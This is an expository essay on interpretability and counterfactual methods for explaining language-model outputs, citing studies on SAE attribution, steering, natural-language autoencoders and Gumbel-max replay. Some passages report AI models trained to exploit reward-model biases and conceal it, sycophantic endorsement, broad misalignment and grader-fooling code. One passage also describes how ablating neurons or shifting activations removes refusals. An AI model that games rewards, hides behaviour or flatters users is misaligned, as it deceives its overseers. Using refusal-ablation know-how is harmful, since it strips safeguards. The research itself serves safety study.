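Most of these measurements concern a single next token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, patches activations between prompts with intact and corrupted numbers and records how the logit of one target token changes. Predicting one token takes one pass through the network and no random draws, so the effect of a patch can be measured exactly. Once the model has sampled a few words, the two runs may contain different text, and their activations no longer have an obvious match.

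Patching could only partly explain why the word "goblin" appears halfway through an answer. Patching at that word could show which components raised its probability from 1% to 5%, given the preceding text, but not why that text led to giving the fault a nickname. It also couldn't explain why the random draw selected "goblin", because the draw happens after the network has computed the probabilities.

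To study a whole answer, we can use the log-probability of its complete text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(C \mid c) = \sum_{i} \log p(T_i \mid c, T_1, \ldots, T_{i-1})$$

$C$ is the answer and $c$ is the prompt. This sum covers hundreds of words unrelated to goblins, so a component that matters for grammar or for naming programming languages will also score highly. Subtracting the result for a goblin-free answer to the same prompt removes much of this unrelated contribution, and averaging over many such pairs removes more. The researcher then has to change the suspected component and generate new answers, because the behaviour could return in different words.

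### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did all of this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their first case was a model trained to give inaccurate health information, which then misbehaved more broadly. They chose prompts that led to both misaligned and acceptable answers, and collected 35 pairs, each with one answer of each kind to the same prompt. In the second case, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs.

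They looked for causes among the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Theirs typically has two million directions. Each is a latent, and many correspond to a recognisable topic or style. For latent $i$ and prompt token $t$, they estimated how much less likely the answer would become if they replaced the latent's activity with its average over many other prompts:

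$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The latent's direction is $d_i$, the activation is $a_t$ and the average activation is $\bar a$. The gradient $g_t$ measures how changes in the activation affect the loss, which is low when the answer is likely. A latent gets a high score only if it is more active than usual and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. Scoring by the gradient alone would also pick out latents that could produce the answer but were inactive at the time.

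Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these scores over the prompt's tokens and took the difference between the bad answer and the good one. They then averaged the differences over the pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest results.

Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and a language model's activations at the prompt do not depend on later text. The activations in the formula are therefore the same for both answers, and only the gradients differ. So the method can't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion and the good answer on another, which depended on the random draws. It estimates which activity at the prompt made bad answers more likely relative to good ones, which helps explain the behaviour rate.

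The researchers tested each of the 100 latents by steering with it. They subtracted its direction from the activations of the misaligned model and added it to those of a separate model that behaved well, then had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many latents reduced the bad behaviour in the first model or produced it in the second. The researchers also tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. In both models, fewer of these worked and their average effect was smaller.

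The same latent came first in both lists and had the largest effect of all those tested when added to the well-behaved model. It increased misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature, and the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

The steering tests use newly generated answers, which guards against a lucky choice of latents from only 35 pairs. But adding the provocative latent makes a model write aggressive, extreme text, which a grader may well mark as misaligned whatever caused the original answers. Adding the latent shows that it can produce bad behaviour, but subtracting a latent from the misaligned model is better evidence of what was already causing that behaviour.

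Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using on-policy text, meaning answers sampled from the model. If a researcher writes an answer full of goblins and runs attribution on it, the method will find latents that would have made this text more likely, even if the model would never have produced it.

### What an image prompt leaves open

The prompt "A photo of a person" does not specify a gender, so the model has to determine it some other way. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers that do this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model's self-attention layers relate parts of the picture to one another, while its cross-attention layers respond to the prompt.

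Zaleska and colleagues generated pictures from general prompts and had a separate classifier label each one, for instance as a man or a woman. For every layer and denoising step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the activations. Probes worked better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. They suggest that the choice starts in the random noise, and that self-attention combines scattered cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

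The researchers tested the idea by steering the activations at two to four selected layers. They moved them along the direction in activation space that a probe's weights define. The table shows how far the resulting pictures were from the desired mix of people, so lower numbers are better.

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
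| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Their method in the main comparison | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Best rival method for each attribute | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

If the target is an equal split, a gender score of 0.564 means about 90% of the pictures show the same gender. Steering after cross-attention reduces this to about 76%, and steering after self-attention to about 56%.

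Self-attention therefore seems to be the better place to steer, but for every attribute, at least one other method reduced bias more. Steering self-attention did produce pictures that matched the prompt slightly better than those from the other methods. Retraining only the self-attention layers worked better than retraining the cross-attention layers for gender, but worse for age and race.

The even split also comes from outside the network, because the program picks the direction of steering at random for each batch of pictures, with equal chances for each option. The score mainly measures how reliably steering can override the network's bias, which returns as soon as the steering stops.

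A probe shows where a researcher can read the gender from the activations, but the network may have determined it earlier. Steering has the same problem, because changing a layer that only passes the gender along would also change the picture. Patching activations between two pictures with the same prompt and different noise would test this more directly.

Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model uses a different mechanism when a prompt leaves an attribute open than when it specifies one. They trained probes on the activations to tell pictures of men generated from the general prompt apart from those generated from "a photo of a man". The probes were right 62% of the time, not far above chance, although probes for some other attributes reached nearly 90%. However, steering directions learned from explicit prompts reduced gender bias just as well as those learned from general prompts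 (0.087 against 0.089), so the two mechanisms probably have a good deal in common.

In a larger model, SDXL, the researchers steered "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best of its 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of pictures. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. Steering 20 randomly chosen layers still succeeded in 51%, so the influence is stronger in some layers but not confined to them.

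### How many neurons matter?

If a behaviour depended on very few neurons, finding them would make a precise repair much easier. Researchers have linked particular neurons and attention heads to memorised training examples. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) claim in *SoK*, a survey and framework for the security of language models, that only 1–2% of neurons causally influence whether a model refuses harmful requests.

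That figure comes from two layers of one model, LLaMA2-7B. The researchers classified 1.88% of the neurons in layer 1 and 0.88% of those in layer 3 as critical. Testing each neuron separately would have taken too much computation, so they trained a classifier to predict safety from the activations and selected the neurons whose classifier weights had a z-score above 2.5 or below -2.5. Even if the weights were random and followed a bell curve, about 1.24% of the neurons would pass that cut-off, so the percentage is little evidence of how concentrated the influence is.

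When Zhao and colleagues switched off all the selected neurons in every layer, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 0% to between 47% and 58%, depending on the model. This suggests that the neurons affect refusals, though the evidence would be more convincing alongside a test that switched off the same number of random neurons. The models still refused about half of the requests, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to redundancy. When they instead shifted all the activations in every layer towards those for harmless requests, the models answered 93–96% of the harmful ones, so the influence on refusals evidently extends well beyond the selected neurons.

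### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary language. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that writes a short description of an activation and one that rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The researchers trained both models to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible, and the rebuilt activations recovered 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

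The method helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the descriptions had already mentioned Russian before that word. Descriptions from five such conversations mentioned the eventual language well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. This is good evidence that the examples caused the fault, though retraining without them would be a stronger test.

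They also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately altered. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An automated investigator passed if it discovered that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

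Investigators with the natural-language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural-language descriptions connected the strange habits to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits investigators found. When an investigator could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing.

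The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes include details that are not in the text, although the general theme is usually right and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. The choice of layer also matters, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the altered Haiku never mentioned reward models. The researchers built the autoencoder from a copy of the altered model, so some of the content could have come from information already in the copy and not from the activation.

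### Predicting what an edit will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools also help to explain faults that nobody planted. Three of the four authors had worked on natural-language autoencoders, one of the tools tested, and the fourth had led the work on another, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

They first used an automated procedure called CHIVE to build a large collection of faults with tested causes. CHIVE takes prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. A language model flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, it samples the model again, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments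 support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Despite the names, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that the upper limit was 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the number fell to 1 in 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

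| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original (`max`, `min`) | 87% |
| Both renamed (`a`, `b`) | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed (`a`, `min`) | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed (`max`, `offset`) | 7% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |

The two names interacted strongly. Keeping only `min` raised the error rate 14 percentage points above the rate with neutral names, and keeping only `max` raised it 4 points. If these effects added up, the original prompt would have produced the error about 21% of the time, but the actual rate was 87%. The surrounding code made no clear difference, because the rates of 93% and 87% differ by only two responses.

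Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could predict the results of such experiments. They gave it a conversation and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and no if it had changed it by 15 or less; they left out the cases in between. Opus either saw only the conversation or could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

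None of the tools helped. The table gives results for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma, including results from two other predictors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every edit that worked received a higher probability than every edit that did not.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
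| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The researchers got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B, when they allowed more calls, and when they removed their quality filters. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but it did not succeed.

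The tools did affect Opus's predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked. In one example, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and Opus lowered its probability that the edit would work from 0.56 to 0.32.

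The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but only 3 of the 479 edits that worked (0.6%) had descriptions explicitly stating that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Less direct clues were common but added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the conversation.

Reading the model's own reasoning may not help either. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, explaining in one response that it had been a big hit. The show was first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

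Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on these results to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data was just as accurate, so they found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

### What the negative result leaves open

CHIVE's most important limit is that its tools could only read activations. CHIVE excluded patching and steering because changing the prompt would have revealed the answer, and changing the activations would have come close to doing so. Its results are therefore a reason for caution about what we can learn from reading activations alone, not evidence that the interventions used by Dupre la Tour and Mossing fail.

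Nobody knows the best possible score, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. All three tools use only activations, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causal connections may require access to the weights or to the paths between components. The connections may instead be present in the activations, and better tools could find them.

CHIVE was also designed around faults that suit prompt edits. Karvonen and colleagues say in their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that most of these faults are simpler than the behaviour companies examine before releasing a model, such as writing code to fool a grader. In those investigations, companies often need to find out what the model treated as true, and there may be no clean edit to test it. Even so, the researchers think causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive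 evidence until somebody tests them by intervening.

This is compatible with the success on the altered Haiku. When researchers train a strange habit into a model, the activations often contain something that is missing from the prompt. If a recipe request activates the idea of reward-model bias, that is an obvious clue. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was two words in the prompt, and finding them in the activations doesn't show that they affected the output. The case of the Russian answers seems closer to that of the altered models, because training had also created an association that the prompt did not justify.

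Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tool contributed in cases like that one. They gave older versions of Claude descriptions of four findings from the work on natural-language autoencoders, left out the causes, and asked for five guesses each time. The reported cause was among the first three guesses in 60% to 100% of attempts. They wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier, and an investigator would still have to rule out the two wrong guesses among the three. But if a language model can suggest the right cause this often, testing a suggested cause is harder than coming up with one.

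The goblins turned up in answers to questions that had nothing to do with creatures, so a tool that picks out ideas missing from the prompt might well detect them. Researchers would still have to suppress the corresponding activity in the network and count the goblins again, with and without the Nerdy prompt, to find out whether suppressing it makes them rarer.

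## Whether a different prompt has one definite counterfactual output

With the invented figures in the goblin table, Gumbel-max replay gives an 80% chance that the goblin in the crash answer would have disappeared without the Nerdy prompt. A new run without the prompt has a 99% chance of containing no goblin. Both calculations start from the same probabilities. Their results differ because they use different meanings of "would have" for a process that is partly random.

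Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. keep the random draws of the original run when they generate a counterfactual. Beckers thinks we can find out what the model might have written simply by running it on the different prompt.

### Pseudo-random numbers and true chance

Beckers distinguishes two ways of interpreting a language model. On the literal interpretation, it is a program on a deterministic computer, and its random numbers are pseudo-random because the seed fixes them. Anyone who knew the seed and the exact code could work out the one output that a different prompt would have produced.

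He thinks such answers have little value. Suppose the software takes its seed from the clock, and somebody ran a prompt on Tuesday. A different prompt might have given a completely different output on Tuesday than on Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the model or the prompt. A defender of replay can respond that a question about one past run is supposed to hold everything else fixed, including the day. Even so, the answer may be no help in predicting the next run.

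On the idealised reading, each token is drawn truly at random, with the probabilities the network computes. Computer scientists usually interpret programs that use random numbers this way, and Beckers considers it the intended reading of a language model.

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) provides the causal models for this reading. In Judea Pearl's standard framework, a variable's causes and noise term together determine its value. Beckers drops this requirement and uses no hidden noise. Instead, each variable has a probability distribution over its values for every combination of its causes' values. In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if all its causes keep theirs. If any cause changes, the variable follows the distribution for the new combination, and its actual value gives no information about its counterfactual one.

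Suppose somebody bets on heads and the coin lands tails. The bet does not affect the coin, so if she had bet on tails, the coin would still have landed tails and she would have won. A language model has nothing that corresponds to this coin, because the whole prompt is among the causes of every token in the answer. Changing one word of the prompt changes the causes of all of them, and no past outcome carries over. Beckers proves that, for any changed prompt $c'$,

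$$P(Y_{c'} = y' \mid Y_c = y) = P(Y = y' \mid c')$$

The left side is the probability that the output would have been $y'$ under $c'$, given that it was $y$ under the actual prompt $c$. The right side is the probability of $y'$ in a new run on $c'$. The original output makes no difference to the probability of $y'$, and a different prompt has a range of possible counterfactual outputs rather than one definite output.

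*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which sets out a rival account, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to those of the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's counterfactuals concern worlds that differ from ours only in that the supposition is true.

Beckers also argues that Gumbel-max replay fits neither reading. It builds the sampler into the causal model, as the literal reading does. But its users pick a sampler for its convenient properties and assume that this choice doesn't change the language model, which makes sense only on the idealised reading.

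This charge seems too strong for some systems. According to Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, already uses Gumbel-max. If a model uses that sampler and the investigator has the stored states of the random number generator, replay keeps the real sampler and comes close to the literal reading. The charge is stronger when an investigator infers the noise from the text without knowing which sampler produced it.

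### The same rates with different counterfactuals

Beckers uses a small example to show how much the counterfactual output depends on the choice of deterministic model. Suppose goblins appear in 40% of answers under the actual prompt and 60% under another prompt, and the actual answer contained a goblin. Each random draw gives a goblin under both prompts, under neither, or under only one of them. The table shows three ways to divide the draws among these cases. Beckers describes the first two, and the third treats the draws for the two prompts as independent.

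| Draws that give a goblin | No overlap | Full overlap | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only under the actual prompt | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| Only under the other prompt | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| Under both prompts | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| Under neither prompt | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| Chance that this goblin would have vanished | 100% | 0% | 40% |

In every column, 40% of runs on the actual prompt and 60% of runs on the other prompt produce a goblin. With no overlap, the draw that produced this goblin produces one only under the actual prompt, so the goblin would certainly have vanished under the other. With full overlap, it would certainly have remained. With fresh sampling, there is a 40% chance that it would have vanished, because 40% of new runs on the other prompt have no goblin.

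We cannot determine which column is right by collecting more data on the rates. A million runs of each prompt would measure the 40% and the 60% very precisely, but all three columns have those same rates. The columns differ in the share of draws that give a goblin under both prompts, and an ordinary run shows what its draw does under only one. Statisticians say that the counterfactual is not identifiable from such data. Medicine has the same problem, since nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

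An investigator with access to the software can find out which column describes the sampler by running both prompts on the same stored draw. But a programmer can change the column without affecting either rate, so users would notice no difference. For example, an end-to-end sampler gives full overlap if it always lists "goblin" first, but no overlap if it lists "goblin" first under the actual prompt and last under the other.

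Fresh sampling gives the same answer as the independent column. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, point out that independent noise and fully shared noise are just two of many possible assumptions about how outcomes under different conditions are related. In their view, using fresh sampling as a counterfactual therefore assumes that luck under one prompt is independent of luck under another. Beckers can answer that true chance involves no hidden luck to make assumptions about. The two positions predict the same numbers, so no experiment on the outputs could distinguish them.

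### Why keep the original luck?

The main argument for Gumbel-max comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) asked whether patients who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. They noted that samplers with identical probabilities could give different answers. Some answers were strange, because a patient's outcome could change to one that the new treatment had made less likely, even though the chance of the actual outcome was unchanged.

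They introduced counterfactual stability to exclude such cases. They proved that when there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an assumption epidemiologists already used. Monotonicity means that if a treatment raises the overall survival rate, it never kills a patient who would have survived without it. In the goblin example, the other prompt raises the rate of goblins, so monotonicity rules out any draw that gives a goblin only under the actual prompt. Only the full-overlap column meets this condition, so the goblin would have remained under the other prompt.

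Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test the choice of Gumbel-max. They justify it by causal intuition, and Ravfogel and colleagues add simplicity and the precedent of Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, in which people choose the option with the highest score after random noise is added. That precedent is a reason to find Gumbel-max natural, but not evidence about how any particular program would have behaved.

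Stability can also allow results that it seems designed to prevent. Haugh and Singal give an example with three outcomes:

| Outcome | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20% | 20% |
| Better | 30% | 20% |
| Best | 50% | 60% |

Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Stability still allows a "bad" outcome under treatment, because treatment lowers the chance of "better" and leaves the chance of "bad" unchanged. Gumbel-max replay gives this impossible outcome a probability of about 6%. Haugh and Singal therefore want knowledge of the particular subject to justify stability. They also show that Gumbel-max is not the only stable model.

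Oberst and Sontag wanted to find cases that deserve a closer look. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on data that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard methods rated the new policy above the existing one, though it was much worse. Replay overrated it just as much on average, but also identified the 10% of patients who had died and would supposedly have lived under the new policy. The record of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

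So replay helped reveal the fault even though its prediction for this patient was wrong. The error came from the missing glucose data, not the Gumbel assumption. The experiment did not test whether another sampler would have picked the same patients.

### Comparing models with shared noise

Shared noise has a use that does not depend on any claim about past outputs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues run two language models on the same questions with the same draws, so that neither has better luck. This leaves the expected difference in their scores unchanged, but it can make the estimate more precise. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores,

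$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R_1 - R_2) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R_1 - R_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R_1, R_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the same draws tend to make both models right or both wrong. Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time and the other 60%. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. If the models share draws and every draw that makes the weaker model correct also makes the better one correct, they differ on only 20% of draws. The variance is then 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the same precision takes a third as many samples. If no shared draw makes both models correct, the variance is 0.96 and the comparison needs twice as many samples as with separate draws.

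Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared versions of Llama with one billion and three billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 0.034. The reduction was 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. For one-word answers, an evaluator with access to the probabilities can calculate the difference exactly without sampling, so the method matters more for longer answers.

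The saving is a good reason to share noise in an evaluation, but it doesn't show that replay gives the output a different prompt would have produced in a single case. The evaluation estimates the average difference correctly whichever column of the goblin table describes the sampler, and the column affects only how precise that estimate is.

This no longer holds when a judge compares the models' answers in pairs and counts wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. Each prompt has one preferred answer and one worse answer, and a model wins a comparison when it gives the preferred answer and the other model does not.

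| | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| Model B | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| Model C | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model A ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise, and more data would not change either ranking. Shared noise turns many wins that are due to chance into ties. In this example, it also ranks the models by how often they give the preferred answer.

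The ranking of real models also depended on whether they shared noise. When GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from chatbot users, Llama 3.1 8B tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself under separate noise, but ranked first alone under shared noise. People who ask two chatbots the same question get separate noise, so the win rate measured that way better describes their experience. Shared noise is more useful for finding small differences between models.

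### Does a preference for similar outputs hinder explanation?

Beckers accepts that counterfactual stability is useful for comparing models, but he objects that it favours outputs close to the original, which is a disadvantage for explaining an output. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output. A bias towards similar outputs makes such changes unnecessarily hard to find.

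Fresh sampling makes an edit look more effective. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the change of prompt seemed almost twice as likely to remove A with fresh draws as with replay, but much of that effect was chance. In another of Beckers's examples, a model gives one of 1,000 equally likely outputs, and changing the input doesn't affect the probabilities. The output would certainly have been the same under counterfactual stability, but under fresh sampling it would have been different with a probability of 99.9%. If a large chance of a different output were enough to explain the original one, an irrelevant edit would explain almost any rare output.

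Fresh samples from the edited prompt therefore need to be compared with new runs on the original prompt. This comparison measures how the edit changes the rate of the behaviour, but not how it would have changed one particular output.

Beckers also shows that stability does not require a deterministic model. Investigators can remove the outcomes that stability forbids and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In a case with three possible outcomes, this method gives probabilities of 40% and 60% to the two remaining outcomes, while Gumbel-max gives them 35% and 65%. Both results satisfy stability, so the difference comes from an extra assumption in Gumbel-max that nobody has justified.

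His alternative also has a problem, because it can give the wrong total when applied to many past answers. With the earlier rates of 40% under the actual prompt and 60% under the other, the 40% of answers with a goblin all keep it, and each of the remaining 60% gains one with a probability of 60%. This implies that 76% of the answers would have had a goblin under the other prompt, although that prompt produces goblins only 60% of the time. Gumbel-max gives the correct total, because only a third of the answers without a goblin gain one. Anyone adding up counterfactuals over many logs therefore has a good reason to prefer a deterministic model, even if the choice of Gumbel noise is partly arbitrary.

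### Starting noise in image models

Much of this dispute does not arise for an image model that uses DDIM. The software draws an array of starting noise without using the caption, then feeds it into the network. The array is like the coin in the betting example, because changing the caption does not change the array's causes. Even under Beckers's rules, the array keeps its value if the causal model includes it as a separate variable.

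The picture is then a fixed function of the caption and the array. Beckers shows that his account and Pearl's agree about deterministic functions, where the counterfactual is the function's output for the changed input. If somebody saved the array used to generate the goblin in the programmer's office, and the computation is reproducible, both sides should accept that running a new caption with that array shows what the picture would have been.

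The frequencies alone would still not determine which picture a given array would produce under a different caption. A programmer could write a sampler that reverses the sign of every number in the array whenever the caption mentions a desk. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so each caption would produce the same mix of pictures as before, but a given array would now produce a different picture when the caption mentions a desk. We can rule this out by reading the code.

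Someone could make the same argument about text, since software can store a language model's draws too. But an image array can have a similar effect under many captions, as the trigger patches do. A language model's draws have no such link to content, except that Gumbel-max links them to particular words by giving each token its own number.

Other image models fall in between. Each DDPM step is formally defined only as a probability distribution that depends on the caption, and that description allows fresh draws for a different caption, as Beckers uses for tokens. Models that generate an image token by token raise the same questions as text models.

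### Which questions need which answer

A company choosing a prompt for future users can ignore most of this dispute and compare how often each prompt produces the behaviour in fresh samples. Fresh sampling is also the only option for people without access to the model's probabilities or stored noise. Beckers suggests using fresh sampling to test whether a model can correctly describe how it would have answered a different question.

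When a single harmful output is under investigation, however, and the provider kept the random number generator's states and the exact software, the investigator can replay the program with a different prompt and determine what it would have done. The investigator should report which sampler was used, because another sampler that produces the same behaviours at the same rates might have given the opposite answer.

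Without those records, investigators may only be able to give a range. Haugh and Singal use the case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court may want to know how likely it is that the scans would have saved her, and they calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the data. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), ranges that allow for every possible causal model are often very wide, and sometimes run from 0 to 1. For the goblin table, the range of 80% to 100% is narrow enough to be useful because the two rates are so different. Investigators can narrow a range by adding assumptions such as stability, if they can defend them.

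To see how much the choice of sampler matters in practice, researchers could replay the same past outputs with several samplers that have identical probabilities and check whether the outputs trace to the same parts of the prompt each time. Oberst and Sontag call for research into how sensitive their results are to the choice of causal model, as do Chatzi and colleagues. So far, Chatzi and colleagues have found that sharing noise makes texts more similar under both Gumbel-max and an end-to-end sampler, but this doesn't show whether the two samplers would give the same cause for a particular goblin.

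## At what point in a reasoning trace the behaviour is decided

To study their security incidents, Anthropic's researchers cut transcripts off at a few chosen actions and generated many continuations from each point. Doing the same after every sentence of an answer, and counting the goblins in the continuations, shows where in the text the behaviour became likely.

The method suits models that write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Suppose the model wrote eight sentences of reasoning before the crash answer. The table gives invented behaviour rates for two such traces, both followed by an answer that mentioned a goblin.

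| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning point | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 82% | 85% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Gradual drift | 5% | 15% | 28% | 39% | 52% | 63% | 76% | 88% | 100% |

In the top row, the rate stays near 5% for three sentences and jumps to 82% after the fourth, which might be "An explanation with a character in it would be more fun." A reader could easily miss this turning point because the sentence doesn't mention goblins. In the bottom row, each sentence adds a similar amount, 10 to 13 points.

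The investigator picked traces that ended in a goblin, so both rates have to rise to 100%, and only the shape of the rise is informative. With 100 continuations at each cut, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a rise of 13 points could be due to chance.

The rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence the model could have written there, weighted by their probabilities:

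$$r(S_1, \ldots, S_{i-1}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{i-1})\; r(S_1, \ldots, S_{i-1}, s)$$

This limits how likely a turning point can be. If 5% of traces lead to goblins on average, but 82% do after a particular fourth sentence, the model had at most a 6% chance of writing that sentence (0.05/0.82). A jump this large therefore means that an unlikely draw mattered, although the prompt and the weights determined how the model continued from it. If the rate were already 95% before the first sentence, the prompt and the weights would have made the outcome nearly certain, and no jump this large could occur.

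### Counterfactual importance

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to mathematics. They chose ten hard problems that a small version of DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences each, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

They compared the final answers $A$ that follow a sentence $S_i$ with the answers $A'$ that follow when the model writes some other sentence, $T_i$, in its place. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

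$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only the replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, according to a program that scores how similar two sentences are. Without this condition, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would look unimportant, because most replacements would repeat it. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. If goblins appear in 82% of answers after the fourth sentence and in 5% after its replacements, the divergence is 1.44. A change from 50% to 52% gives only 0.0008.

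Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Calculations mattered most when measured by an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately.

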